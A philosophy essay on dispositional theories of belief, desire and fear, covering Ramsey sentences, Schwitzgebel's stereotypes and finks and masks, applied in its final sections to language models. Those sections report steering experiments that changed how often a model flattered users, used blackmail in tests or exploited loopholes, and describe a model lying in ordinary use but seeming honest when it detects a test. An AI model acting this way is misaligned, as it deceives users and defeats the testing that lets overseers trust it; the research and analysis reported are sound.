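Stalnaker's sentences are closer to the second case. Otto leaves his umbrella at home, doesn't water the garden, and tells a neighbour that it is raining. He might believe that it is raining, like getting wet, want his plants to live and want to be honest. Or he might believe that it is dry, want to stay dry without carrying an umbrella needlessly, want his plants to die and want to deceive the neighbour. Either combination explains everything he did. If we watched him for longer, a strange enough set of desires could explain the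 new behaviour too.

The second interpretation is absurd partly because people seldom want their plants to die, and partly because Otto was standing at the window looking at the rain. The two sentences cover only what beliefs and desires lead to, not what causes them. Stalnaker knew this and added a requirement that, under good conditions, people believe something because it is true.

Mathematics causes a different problem. A theorem is true in every possible world, so adding it to Otto's other beliefs doesn't change which worlds make them all true, or which actions would tend to satisfy his desires in those worlds. The definition therefore implies that Otto believes every theorem, including those he has never heard of. Stalnaker accepted this conclusion and tried to explain apparent ignorance of mathematics as ignorance of what mathematical sentences mean, but most people will see this conclusion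 as a reason to doubt the definition.

### Defining all the mental words at once

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, extended joint definition to every mental word. He introduced his method with a detective in a country house, who announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z the lead pipe, and so on. The listeners have never heard these names and learn what they mean only from the story. The detective could have told the same story without names by beginning "There are three people such that …". If the listeners discover that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

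Lewis treated ordinary talk about minds as a story of the same kind. It consists of platitudes about how mental states result from what happens to the senses, affect one another and lead to behaviour. "Belief" and "desire", like "X" and "Y", name whatever plays the corresponding parts in the story.

Here is a toy theory with just two mental states, b for the belief that it is raining and d for the desire to stay dry:

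1. Light from falling rain reaching the eyes tends to cause b.
2. A cold soaking tends to cause d.
3. b and d together tend to cause a person who is going out to take an umbrella.

To get what logicians call the Ramsey sentence of the theory, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, we replace the names with variables and put "there are" in front, which in symbols is "∃":

∃x₁∃x₂ [(light from falling rain reaching the eyes tends to cause x₁) & (a cold soaking tends to cause x₂) & (x₁ and x₂ together tend to cause a person who is going out to take an umbrella)]

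If we write T(x₁, x₂) for everything in the square brackets, we can define both states, using a form that Schlosser gives for pain:

S believes that it is raining if and only if ∃x₁∃x₂ [T(x₁, x₂) & S is in x₁]

S wants to stay dry if and only if ∃x₁∃x₂ [T(x₁, x₂) & S is in x₂]

No mental word appears to the right of "if and only if", so the definition is no longer circular. When Otto enjoys the rain, he is in x₁ but not x₂, so he believes that it is raining but takes no umbrella.

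Lewis also required that only one set of states fit the story, or at least that one set come closest. The toy theory doesn't meet this requirement, because the belief that the sky is cloudy would fit x₁ about as well as the belief that it is raining. A fuller theory would need more platitudes to separate them, such as that people who think it is raining expect wet streets. It would also need more variables, for the belief about the office and the wish to play the cello. Lewis described the form such platitudes would take but didn't write out the whole theory, which would need a separate place for each belief a person might have.

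This answers the charge of circularity but gives up the idea that statements about belief are only about behaviour, because a Ramsey sentence is true only if there are inner states that cause things. Lewis expected physiologists to find that brain states play these roles, and it would then follow logically that the belief is a brain state. Theories that define mental states by their causes and effects are called functionalist. Lewis described himself in *Reduction of Mind* as "an ex-Rylean" who kept "some part of the Rylean legacy".

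Schlosser argues that a behaviourist can use the same sentences. The variables could stand for the causal bases of dispositions to behave, just as a glass's molecular structure is the causal basis of its fragility. He thinks philosophers overlooked this because they treated a disposition as a conditional about the whole person, which leaves out the inner states that interact to produce the behaviour. Schlosser himself rejects behaviourism for other reasons. But a behaviourist who followed his suggestion would have to accept one inner state for the belief and another for the desire, with separate causes and a joint effect. Hempel wanted a translation so that he could speak only of what others can observe, and these inner states seem to defeat that purpose.

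### Keeping the pattern without the translation

In the 2002 version of his account, Schwitzgebel agrees with Chisholm that we can't replace talk of belief with talk of behaviour, but argues that a dispositionalist doesn't need to. His view is often called liberal dispositionalism because it places no restriction on the kinds of dispositions that can belong to a belief.

Schwitzgebel starts from the idea of a stereotype, a cluster of properties that people tend to associate with something. The stereotype of a tiger includes stripes and four legs, though a tiger that has lost a leg is still a tiger. In a dispositional stereotype, the properties are all dispositions. A hot-tempered person, for example, is disposed to get angry at small provocations, to cool off slowly after a quarrel and to feel frustrated as soon as he is thwarted. Schwitzgebel says that having such a personality trait is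 nothing more than matching its stereotype, and that the same is true of having a belief.

His main example is Joe, who believes that there is beer in his fridge. Three kinds of disposition belong to the stereotype for this belief:

- Behavioural dispositions are dispositions to speak and act. Joe would say that there is beer in the fridge, and would go there if he wanted one.
- Phenomenal dispositions are dispositions to have conscious experiences. Joe would feel surprise if he found no beer, and might say to himself silently that there is some.
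- Cognitive dispositions are dispositions to enter mental states that are not just conscious experiences. Joe would conclude that there is beer in the house, or form new desires that fit the belief.

Some dispositions are mixtures, such as the disposition to search the fridge anxiously if the beer seems to have run out.

No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for a belief. Even feeling that a sentence is true isn't enough, because people sometimes feel this about sentences they don't understand. Joe has the belief if he matches the stereotype closely enough and in the right respects, and what counts as enough depends on why we are asking. Schwitzgebel describes a child who has read that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but isn't sure whether the Pilgrims were refugees, warriors or Native Americans. We might say that she believes it if we want to know how she will do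 in a quiz on dates, but not if we want to know whether she realises that Europeans landed there, even though her state of mind is the same in both cases.

The dispositions hold only if other things are equal. Joe may be too stingy to offer his beer to a thirsty guest, or even to admit that he has any, and this is no evidence that he lacks the belief. Schwitzgebel says such a deviation from the stereotype is excused, and points out that useful generalisations of many kinds have unstated exceptions. For example, traffic on the Los Angeles freeways slows at about five o'clock on weekdays, unless it is a holiday or a freak snowstorm has closed the roads.

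Schwitzgebel would treat Otto the same way. If Otto goes out without an umbrella because he enjoys the rain, we can still expect him to say that it is raining, to conclude that the streets are wet and to be surprised if he finds them dry. Leaving the umbrella behind is his only deviation from what we expect of someone who believes it is raining. If he also hangs out his washing, sincerely denies that it is raining and is astonished by the puddles, his love of rain no longer excuses the deviations. Schwitzgebel considered a general rule that a deviation is excused when it doesn't lead us to expect many others. He decided that the rule would only restate what people already mean by "other things being equal", and that we have to rely on practised judgement.

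Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", creatures that have beliefs and desires about the weather but are constitutionally unable to act on them. If such creatures are possible, belief can't consist in dispositions to behave. Schwitzgebel also counts dispositions to feel and think, which helps him answer this objection. He replies that the weather watchers would still feel surprise and draw conclusions, and that their inability to act is a standard excuse for the missing behaviour.

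The account is most useful when someone matches only part of a stereotype. Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. At lunch with a friend she sincerely denies it, but she is frightened when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes. A degree of belief of 0.6 would describe her poorly, because in some situations she is confident that he smokes and in others she is confident that he doesn't. Schwitzgebel says that she is in between believing and not believing, and that once we have described her dispositions there is no further fact about what she really believes. Representationalists may disagree, since they can ask whether the belief is stored in her mind. But "in between" seems to describe Geraldine better than a plain "yes" or "no".

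### What the liberal view gives up

If Hempel's programme had worked, it would have explained what beliefs are to someone who had no mental concepts. Schwitzgebel's account can't do this, because it explains one belief using other beliefs, desires and feelings. He replies that this is circular only for someone who wants to reduce all talk of belief to something else, which he doesn't. His reply is fair, but many philosophers were interested in dispositions because they hoped to show how a purely physical thing could have a mind, and his account is neutral on that question.

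He also offers the account only as an "explication", Carnap's word for a cleaned-up version of an everyday concept, and allows that a representational theory may be more useful for some purposes. To him, asking which account gives the real metaphysical truth about belief is like asking whether an ace is really the highest card, regardless of the game. His account does not settle whether beliefs are inner states, which is what Ryle's critics wanted to know.

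On the liberal view, observation alone also can't settle whether someone has a belief. An observer can check whether Joe goes to the fridge, but not whether he feels surprise, and has to judge which failures to excuse. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini prefer a "narrow" dispositionalism, which leaves out phenomenal dispositions. They say they know of no argument by Schwitzgebel that including phenomenal dispositions explains more than behavioural and cognitive dispositions do together. The weather watchers example doesn't provide one, since their readiness to draw conclusions might be enough to make them believers. Suppose two beings would behave and reason in exactly the same way, but only one of them would feel anything. On the narrow view they have the same beliefs, while on Schwitzgebel's view the one that feels nothing is at most a borderline case of a believer.

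## Do desire and fear fit the analysis as well as belief does?

Desire fits the dispositional analysis about as well as belief does. Wanting something is largely being disposed to do, notice and enjoy certain things under various conditions, and nothing in particular has to be going on in the person at the time. Fear fits less well, because the word covers both lasting states, which are as dispositional as beliefs, and moments of fright, which usually include a feeling. Ryle classed feelings as occurrences rather than dispositions.

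### Wanting as a tendency to bring something about

On the usual dispositional account of desire, which is half of Stalnaker's joint definition, wanting something means being disposed to do what would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, this account is so popular that its opponent Schroeder calls it the "standard theory". Suppose the boy by the frozen pond wants to skate. He looks for his skates, pleads with his mother and, when she refuses, asks whether the ice will be thicker by Sunday. These acts have little in common except that each would help get him onto the ice if his beliefs were true.

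In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle also treated motives as dispositions, rejecting the theory that a motive is a felt impulse. In one of his examples, a man interested in symbolic logic reads about it, works on its problems and neglects lectures on other subjects. If his interest were a series of felt itches, it would be unclear what motive he works from between them. A stronger interest would also mean sharper itches, which would distract him from the logic. Ryle concluded that the interest explains the man's work the way brittleness explains why a glass broke when a stone hit it. Something else usually explains the timing. A man may pass the salt out of politeness, but he passes it at that moment because he heard his neighbour ask.

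Taken literally, the standard theory counts too many things as wants. A commuter who drives to work every day is disposed to act in a way that wears out his tyres, and he knows this, but he doesn't want worn tyres. He would gladly drive without wearing them out, and wouldn't take a longer route to wear them out faster. Someone who wanted worn tyres would look for another way to wear them out if driving stopped doing it. So a dispositionalist has to consider how someone's behaviour would change if different means were available, as well as what it tends to cause.

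### Idle wishes and wants that never win

The boy also wishes that last winter had been colder. He can't do anything about that, so on the standard theory he doesn't want it. This isn't a serious problem for the theory, since people say "I wish it had been colder" but not "I want it to have been colder."

A football fan watching a match on television is a harder case. She wants her team to win but doesn't believe she can affect the result. We might say that she would help if she could. But suppose she wants the team to win without her help, because the victory would otherwise be unfair. Then nothing she did could bring about what she wants, and she isn't disposed to try. Strawson's weather watchers, who can't act on any of their desires, raise the same problem.

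Wants that are always outweighed by other wants are easier to explain. Ryle describes a man who is very avaricious and rather fond of gardening. He might never buy an orchid, because he would rather keep the money, but he would plant one if somebody gave it to him. Ryle thought that the strength of a motive consists in how much of a person's activity it directs and whether it prevails when it conflicts with other motives. By contrast, if a man says he wants to play the harp but turns down free lessons when he has nothing else to do, never thinks about harps and doesn't regret any of this, we have good reason to doubt that he wants to play.

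The fan's desire shows in other ways. She can't look away from the screen, groans at a missed shot and would be delighted by a late goal. Some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon and Neil Sinhababu, have suggested that directing attention is part of what desires do. Ryle similarly observed that a homesick person can't help thinking of home, resists suggestions that he stay away longer and is half-hearted about his usual amusements. If he did none of this, we wouldn't call him homesick, whatever feelings he reported. If we include dispositions like these, wanting is a varied pattern, much like Schwitzgebel's stereotype for a belief.

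### Pleasure and the appearance of good

On a rival view, the hedonic theory, a person wants something to be so just in case they are disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to them that it is so. This theory is also dispositional, but the disposition manifests as a feeling rather than an action. It handles the football fan well. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that we can conceive of someone who acts from duty and takes no pleasure in it. For example, a witness may want the truth about a friend's crime to come out even though he expects to be miserable when it does. The theory also seems to count too much as desire, since people can take pleasure in an unexpected compliment they had no prior wish to receive.

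"Pleasure" is also ambiguous. Ryle argued that in one sense, to enjoy digging is just to dig while wanting to dig and not wanting to do anything else. If the hedonic theory used "pleasure" in this sense, it would explain wanting in terms of wanting. So it must use the other sense, in which pleasure is delight, with its thrills and glows. But Ryle noted that a man may be so delighted by a joke that the tickled feeling it gives him is uncomfortable. A hedonic theorist therefore has to say which feelings count as pleasant without defining them as the ones people want to have.

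Another view is that to want something is to see it as good in some way. The philosopher Warren Quinn supported this with the example of a man who turns on every silent radio he sees. The man doesn't want to hear music or news, and sees nothing good about the radios being on. He is disposed to turn them on, but it seems odd to say that he wants them on, and odder to say that the disposition gives him a reason to do it.

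An obvious objection is that a smoker can crave a cigarette he considers worthless. Defenders can reply that the cigarette still looks good to him, just as a stick half under water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. This reply weakens the view, because it is hard to say what "looking good" adds to the smoker's feeling drawn to the cigarette, continually thinking about it and expecting relief from it. A dispositionalist can count all three as manifestations of the desire. The man with the radios has almost none of them, which explains why we hesitate to say he wants anything.

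### Three ways of being afraid

Ryle thought that the word "emotion" covered several different kinds of thing:

- Inclinations are motives such as vanity or a love of gardening.
- Moods are temporary frames of mind such as gloom, which affect most of what a person does while they last.
- Agitations are moods such as panic and embarrassment, in which a person is upset.
- Feelings are pangs, chills and throbs, which come and go within seconds.

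Only agitations can be violent. A woman can be too frightened to run away, but she can't be too fond of gardening to garden. Ryle compared an agitation to an eddy, which forms only where a current meets a rock or another current. He thought people become agitated when something blocks an inclination, or when two inclinations conflict.

"Afraid" can describe a lasting tendency to become frightened, an attitude towards something that might happen, or an episode of fright. Suppose Nadia's neighbour has a dog.

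| Statement | What is hypothetical | What is categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia is afraid of dogs. | She would keep away from a dog if she saw one, and would be frightened if it came close. | Nothing has to be happening now. |
| Nadia fears that the neighbour's dog will get out. | She would check the gate if she passed it, and would be relieved to hear that the dog had moved away. | Nothing has to be happening now, but the thought may keep coming back to her. |
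| Nadia panicked when the dog ran at her. | For those moments she was liable to scream, freeze or forget the way out. | The dog ran at her, and she did or felt some of the things that people do and feel in a panic. |

Being afraid of dogs fits the dispositional view well. Ryle pointed out that we use words like "worried" and "embarrassed" both for passing moods and for susceptibility to them, much as "Ireland is rainy" may mean that it is raining there now or that it usually rains there. Nadia's fear of dogs is a susceptibility to fright together with an inclination to keep away. If she avoids dogs for ten years, she may not be frightened once, so counting her frights would be a poor way to measure her fear.

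Nadia may fear for weeks that the dog will get out without being anxious the whole time. Ryle said that people in such a condition keep relapsing into it. Fear may differ slightly from belief in this respect. Nadia could believe for years that the neighbour's gate is green without ever thinking about it, but it would be strange to say that she had feared for years that the dog would escape if the thought had never troubled her.

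Statements about panic are mixed, like other statements about moods. Ryle held that someone who panics even briefly is, for that moment, liable to stiffen or shriek, for example, or unable to remember where the fire escape is. His comparison of agitations to eddies works less well for sudden fright. He counted being startled as an agitation, but a loud bang can make a person jump before it has blocked anything they wanted to do.

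### The chill itself

When the dog ran at her, Nadia also felt a chill. The chill is the hardest part of fear for a dispositionalist to explain, because it lasts a few seconds and doesn't seem to consist in what would happen under other conditions. Suppose she hides her terror perfectly from the neighbour. A dispositionalist can say that she would admit it to a close friend. She probably would, but the reason seems to be what she is feeling now, and that feeling isn't made up of what she might confess later.

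Schwitzgebel's account includes dispositions to have feelings, so it can describe Nadia's standing fear more fully than an account of behaviour alone. It doesn't explain what a feeling is. That isn't a fault in itself, since an account of fragility doesn't have to explain breaking as a further disposition. But it means that some statements about minds are categorical statements about experiences, rather than statements about dispositions to have them.

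Ryle accepted that feelings are occurrences, but tried to limit their importance. On his account, a person who reports a chill of fear reports a chill and diagnoses it, and the diagnosis can be wrong. Someone may mistake a twinge of fear for a twinge of remorse, and a child may not know whether the lump in his throat comes from misery or an oncoming illness. So the words "of fear" link the chill to a wider condition that is largely dispositional. This is plausible for twinges and lumps in the throat, but it is harder to believe that a terrified person has a neutral bodily sensation and merely infers that it is terror.

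Ryle also thought that feelings don't explain much of what people do. A sentimental patriot's heart sinks when he hears that his country is in danger, but he eats as well as ever and keeps to his routine. His feelings are genuine, but they are poor evidence of patriotism. Ryle therefore tied feelings to agitations rather than inclinations. It makes sense to ask what Nadia's motive was for checking the gate, but not for feeling the chill.

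Ryle was less sure about sensations. He said he was not satisfied with his chapter on them, because he had gone along with the official story that perceiving involves having sensations, and he admitted that he did not know the right terms for discussing the subject. This admission mainly concerned perception, but his difficulty was wider. Alston calls words for feelings and sensations the most obvious exceptions to Ryle's general claims about mental words. He also doubts that Ryle could consistently say that moods involve only public occurrences, since being sulky seems to include a disposition to have certain private feelings. Tanney, in her commentary on *The Concept of Mind*, says that many readers, including Ryle himself in later life, thought the book played down private episodes too much.

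These concessions weaken the analysis of fear more than that of desire. Someone can want to become a bishop for twenty years without ever feeling any longing, but it is doubtful that a person who felt nothing would count as panicking.

### Do language models want anything?

On the standard theory, a system can want something without feeling anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the theory to language agents, programs that combine a language model with a stored memory and a procedure for planning. Smallville, a simulated town, contained several such agents. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its plans. On the standard theory, this is good evidence that the agent wanted the party to succeed. On the hedonic theory, the agent has no such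 desire unless it can feel pleasure.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that interpretationism, on which a system has the desires that best make sense of its behaviour, also allows for desire without feeling. But one successful party is not much evidence of what the agent would have done in other circumstances.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently one model, GPT-OSS-20B, pursued a goal. The model had to reach a marked square on a grid, moving one square at a time, and could see the whole grid as text. Its moves were worse on larger grids and on grids with more walls. The researchers also rotated the grids, reflected them, or swapped the start and the goal, none of which changed the difficulty. They found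 no statistically significant difference in how well the model did. So its tendency to head for the goal did not seem to depend on where the goal was, which is some evidence of the flexibility that the commuter with the worn tyres lacks.

They also added a key. When the model needed the key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Another set of grids had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of these runs and reached the goal in 71%, compared with 76% on matching grids without a key.

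It would be an overstatement to say that the model wanted keys. Keys are usually worth collecting in games of this kind, so training on human text may have left it with a tendency to approach them that has little to do with the task, much as Quinn's man tends to turn on radios. Researchers could test whether it wanted the key by seeing whether it would go far out of its way to get it, or find another route when a wall blocked the first. The model headed for the goal square because the prompt set that task, so the experiment shows that it pursues an assigned goal fairly steadily, but not that it has any lasting desire of its own.

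### Fear-like states in language models

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) identified patterns of internal activity, called emotion vectors, for 171 emotion concepts in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, including desperation and frustration. Strengthening or weakening some of these vectors while the model was running, a technique called steering, changed the model's preferences and how often it flattered users, resorted to blackmail in test scenarios or exploited loopholes to get credit for tasks. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), also reports that the vectors tracked the model's reaction as a user described an increasingly dangerous situation.

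These results concern dispositions fairly directly. Strengthening a vector changes how likely the model is to act in various ways in the same context, and several kinds of behaviour change together, which is roughly what Ryle meant by a mood. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts that the vectors affect behaviour, but argues that this falls short of what an emotion does. Fear, for example, also directs attention to threats and makes a person readier to withdraw or confront them. Zare adds that influence on behaviour doesn't establish a lasting disposition of character either. In Ryle's terms, the experiments may have found something like a passing agitation but no counterpart to Nadia's standing fear of dogs.

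Alternatively, the vectors may represent what the model has learned about emotions without putting it in any emotional state. Zare reports that the vectors for the current speaker's emotion overlap with vectors the researchers extracted from stories about other people. The effects of steering don't rule this out, since a novelist's idea of how frightened her heroine is also changes what the heroine does, even if the novelist is calm.

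Later work has found similar patterns in models other than Claude. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports that in two small models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, the main dimension along which emotion vectors varied corresponded closely to how pleasant or unpleasant the emotions are, with correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect match. But as *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) points out, researchers knew long before language models existed that emotional tone is one of the main dimensions of meaning in human language. A network that learns from human text could pick up this arrangement without being in any emotional state. The steering results are therefore better evidence of fear-like dispositions than the arrangement of the vectors is.

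None of these experiments shows whether a model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues write of "functional emotions", and *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) notes that they don't claim that Claude feels them. A model's statement that it is afraid wouldn't show whether it feels fear either. Ryle argued that a person who groans "I feel bored" is doing one of the things that bored people do, rather than reporting the result of an investigation. We judge his sincerity partly by whether the rest of his conduct fits. Researchers can test in the same way whether a model that prints "I'm afraid" also becomes more cautious in its other outputs. If it does, they will have found more of the dispositions that go with fear, but they still won't know whether the model has anything like Nadia's chill.

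## When is the disposition present but the if-then statement false?

A fragile glass might not break if someone struck it, because something could step in and prevent the breaking. This is a problem for the most obvious account of what a disposition is, which philosophers call the simple conditional analysis:

x is disposed to give response R in condition C if and only if x would give R if C held.

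According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all accepted the analysis. Most philosophers now reject it because of finks, masks and mimics.

### Three ways to break the analysis

The philosopher C. B. Martin published the first of these counterexamples in 1994. Suppose a wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined an "electro-fink", a device that senses when a conductor touches a dead wire and instantly makes the wire live. The wire would conduct if a conductor touched it, but until then it is dead. The device can also run in reverse, making a live wire go dead as soon as a conductor touches it.

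A mask blocks the response without removing the disposition. A fragile glass surrounded by packing material wouldn't break if someone struck it, but it is still fragile. A mimic produces the response without the disposition. In an example that Lewis took from Daniel Nolan, a styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam hears the sound, comes running and tears the dish apart.

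| Case | Does it have the disposition? | Would it give the response? |
|---|---|---|
| Dead wire with an electro-fink | No | Yes |
| Live wire with a reversed electro-fink | Yes | No |
| Fragile glass in packing material | Yes | No |
| Styrofoam dish near the man who hates styrofoam | No | Yes |

Lewis (1997) pointed out in *Finkish Dispositions* that a reversed electro-fink need only be a fast circuit breaker, so the example is less fantastic than it may seem. The breaker also answers the objection that if the wire goes dead only after the conductor arrives, it must still be live for a moment and should conduct then. Lewis replied that many responses take time. If the response is a current that lasts long enough to electrocute someone, the breaker can cut it off partway through.

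Choi and Gundersen defend the simple analysis by denying that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. They say it is disposed to break only when struck without the packing. Lewis described a case that counts against this kind of defence, in which a sorcerer resolves to make one glass from a production line unbreakable the instant anything strikes it. The sorcerer hasn't done anything to the glass yet, so it is exactly like the other glasses, which are fragile. Lewis concluded that this one is fragile too, because things that are alike in themselves and obey the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. *Teleological Dispositions* adds that if Choi were right, it would be hard to explain why so many people have found the counterexamples convincing.

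### Lewis's reformed analysis

Lewis kept the if-then statement but added something about what the thing is like inside. On his reformed analysis, x is disposed at time t to give response R to condition C if and only if:

x has at t some intrinsic property B such that, if C happened to x at t and x kept B until some later time t′, C and x's having B would together be an x-complete cause of x's giving R.

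Each clause excludes a case that would otherwise cause trouble:

- B must be intrinsic, which means that it concerns only x itself. Willie is a weak pacifist with a very big brother who is neither. Anyone who bothers Willie will regret it, but the disposition to hurt them belongs to the brother.
- x must have B at t, before anything happens. The dead wire with the electro-fink doesn't yet have the property that would make it conduct, so it isn't live.
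- We have to suppose that x keeps B long enough for the response to occur. The live wire with the circuit breaker would conduct if it kept the property that makes it live, so it is live even though it would in fact lose that property.
- C and B must cause the response. Otherwise B could be the colour of the dead wire, which would stay the same while the electro-fink did its work.
- They must be an x-complete cause, which leaves out nothing about x itself that the response depends on. Suppose that a glass needs two properties to be fragile, has one of them, and would gain the other on being struck. The one it has would help to cause the breaking, but the glass isn't fragile yet.

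The reformed analysis handles finks but not masks. When struck, the packed glass keeps its molecular structure but doesn't break, so the analysis wrongly implies that it isn't disposed to break when struck. Mark Johnston introduced the term "mask" in 1992, and Alexander Bird later gave the example of a poison and its antidote. A person who swallows both may survive even though the poison keeps all the properties that make it deadly. Mimics are also a problem, because the styrofoam's structure helps produce the sound that brings the man who tears it up.

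Lewis thought these cases only show that we must state triggers and responses more carefully. For example, a poison is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it without the antidote, and a fragile thing is disposed to break by a certain direct and standard process. He didn't think every word for a disposition requires a direct process. HIV is a lethal virus even though it kills indirectly, by weakening the body's defences against other infections.

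This reply fits badly with what Lewis said about the sorcerer, because if the packed glass is disposed only to break when struck without packing, its dispositions differ from those of an intrinsically identical unpacked glass. Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, revises Lewis's analysis to try to handle masks as well as finks. But Gebharter (2021), in *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions*, judged that no conditional account yet dealt satisfactorily with all the counterexamples.

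### Counting cases

In 2008 David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed considering many possible situations instead of one. On their account, x is disposed to give response R in condition C if and only if x would give R in a suitable proportion of the cases in which C holds. A case is a scenario that specifies everything that could affect the result, such as how hard the blow is, where it lands and whether there is packing around the glass.

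Suppose, for simplicity, that there are 100 equally important ways of striking a glass. The glass breaks in 80 of them. In the other 20, it survives because it is packed, a sorcerer protects it or the blow is too weak. A steel bar breaks in only 2 of the 100. If the context requires that an object break in at least half the cases, the glass is disposed to break and the bar isn't. Putting the glass in a box doesn't make it less fragile, because the cases without a box still count. The proposal also explains how one glass can be more fragile than another, which a plain if-then statement can't do because it is either true or false.

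Counting the cases is difficult. A glass can be struck in infinitely many ways, and it isn't obvious what proportion one infinite set is of another. Some cases should also matter more than others. If cases close to the actual situation get more weight, a glass that is always kept in packing may count as less fragile, which is the result the proposal was supposed to avoid.

### Super-Spartans and the perfect actor

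Philosophers of mind have long used similar counterexamples. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam imagined a community of "Super-Spartans", whose adults have learned to suppress every involuntary sign of pain. They don't wince, scream or sweat, though they feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone. They may mention it, but only in a pleasant voice. In a second version they won't mention it at all. One of them may be thinking that he'll scream if the pain lasts another minute, and that this would disgrace his family, but nobody else can tell. Putnam concluded that the statement that someone is in pain implies nothing about their behaviour, not even what they would normally do.

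The perfect actor is the opposite case. He feels no pain, but he writhes, sweats and begs for a doctor, even after the audience has gone home. If both cases are possible, pain behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for pain.

Schwitzgebel replies that the Super-Spartans are no more of a problem than a strange planet would be for the dispositional account of solubility. Suppose the planet has only one small patch of water, which its inhabitants keep pure with membranes that instantly seal off anything that falls in. Sugar wouldn't dissolve there, but it would still be soluble. His proviso about other things being equal ("ceteris paribus") applies here too, because the Super-Spartans have a powerful wish to hide their pain, which is a mask in the sense used for glasses.

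A dispositionalist could treat the perfect actor as a mimic, though Schwitzgebel doesn't discuss the actor in this reply. The actor would stop writhing if he no longer wanted to deceive people, but someone really in pain would not.

These replies show that Putnam's argument fails to refute the dispositional view, but they don't show that pain is a disposition. The actor doesn't feel what a person in pain feels, and this seems more important than what he would do if he stopped pretending. Schwitzgebel accepts a dispositional account only of belief and other attitudes, not of pain. Putnam's argument is also weaker against belief. Like Strawson's weather watchers, a Super-Spartan who hid every outward sign of believing that the ice was thin would still draw conclusions from that belief.

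### Is "other things being equal" an empty phrase?

Critics say that the phrase "other things being equal" makes dispositional claims impossible to refute. "If someone struck the glass, it would break, other things being equal" may mean only that it would break unless it didn't, which is also true of an anvil. Martin warned that attempts to be more precise would be circular, because we want to hold the glass's dispositions equal. Lewis pointed out that it doesn't help to suppose instead that nothing inside the glass changes when someone strikes it, because a glass that didn't change at all couldn't bend or vibrate, so it wouldn't break.

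The criticism seems right if the phrase is meant to help define a disposition for someone who doesn't already have the concept. But a claim about a particular thing can still have plenty of content. We can see the packing round a glass without striking the glass, and we can take the glass out and strike it. Unlike the anvil, it will break. Similarly, if we say that Otto believes it is raining but is hiding this from his daughter, we predict that he'll reach for his umbrella once she has left. The claim becomes empty only if we blame every failed prediction on an interference that we can't identify in any other way.

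Under Schwitzgebel's practical test, we may use the phrase when we are content to set certain situations aside as abnormal for the purpose at hand. The normal situation need not be the statistically common one, since most falling objects don't accelerate at exactly 9.8 metres per second squared. People mostly agree on what is normal for Otto because they have lived with other people all their lives. They have much less to go on with a language model. A system prompt that gives the model a character might count as an interference, but it might equally count as normal, because companies deploy models with system prompts all the time.

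### Masks, mimics and finks in language models

These parallels are tentative, because Martin, Lewis and Putnam were not writing about language models. Suppose a system prompt tells a model to play a medieval monk, a user asks whether the sun goes round the earth, and the model answers that it does. If it gives its usual answer as soon as the user ends the game, the instruction masked its disposition to say that the earth goes round the sun, and its output mimicked the monk's belief. Other contexts work more like finks. If a system prompt for a shop's assistant states that the shop has moved, the text that comes with a customer's question also gives the model a new disposition to send people to the new address, and the model would not be pretending when it does so.

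A trained refusal is different because it is in the weights, along with whatever the model has learned. Suppose a company trains a tutoring model not to give pupils the answers. The model declines to say what seven times eight is, but marks 54 wrong and 56 right. It seems natural to say that the refusal masks one of the dispositions that go with knowing the answer and leaves others in place, as when a teacher keeps quiet.

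Philosophers disagree about whether a thing can contain its own mask or fink. Choi imagines an object that has the structure of a glass and also a built-in property that would remove this structure at the first blow. He denies that the object is fragile, but several other philosophers reject his view. Lewis was willing to say that one thing can be disposed both to break and not to break when struck. This disagreement matters less for the tutoring model, because knowing the product of seven and eight involves far more than saying it on request. It would matter more if training had made a model deny something in every context, since there might then be no other sign that the model had ever believed it.

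A model that behaves differently when it detects a test is like a driver who slows down only for speed cameras. The statement "If someone tested it, it would tell the truth" may be true even if the model often lies in ordinary use. Detecting the test masks the model's disposition to lie, and its answers mimic honesty. Manley and Wasserman's proposal describes the problem well, because a model that is honest in every test may still be honest in only a small proportion of all the relevant cases. Their difficulty about infinite sets doesn't arise, since there are only finitely many contexts of a given length, but a tester still has to choose which contexts to count.

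### What the MASK benchmark measures

Researchers need a way to tell what a model believes when something may be interfering with what it says. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to neutral questions with what the same models said under pressure to lie. In effect, it treated pressure as something that can stop a belief from showing, which is similar to what philosophers call a mask. The benchmark's name is unrelated to that term and stands for "Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge".

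They defined a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it to deceive, as long as that answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. A lie is a statement that differs from this belief and is meant to make someone accept it as true. They used scenarios in which a false statement would plausibly mislead someone, such as writing a press statement, but didn't test for the intention itself.

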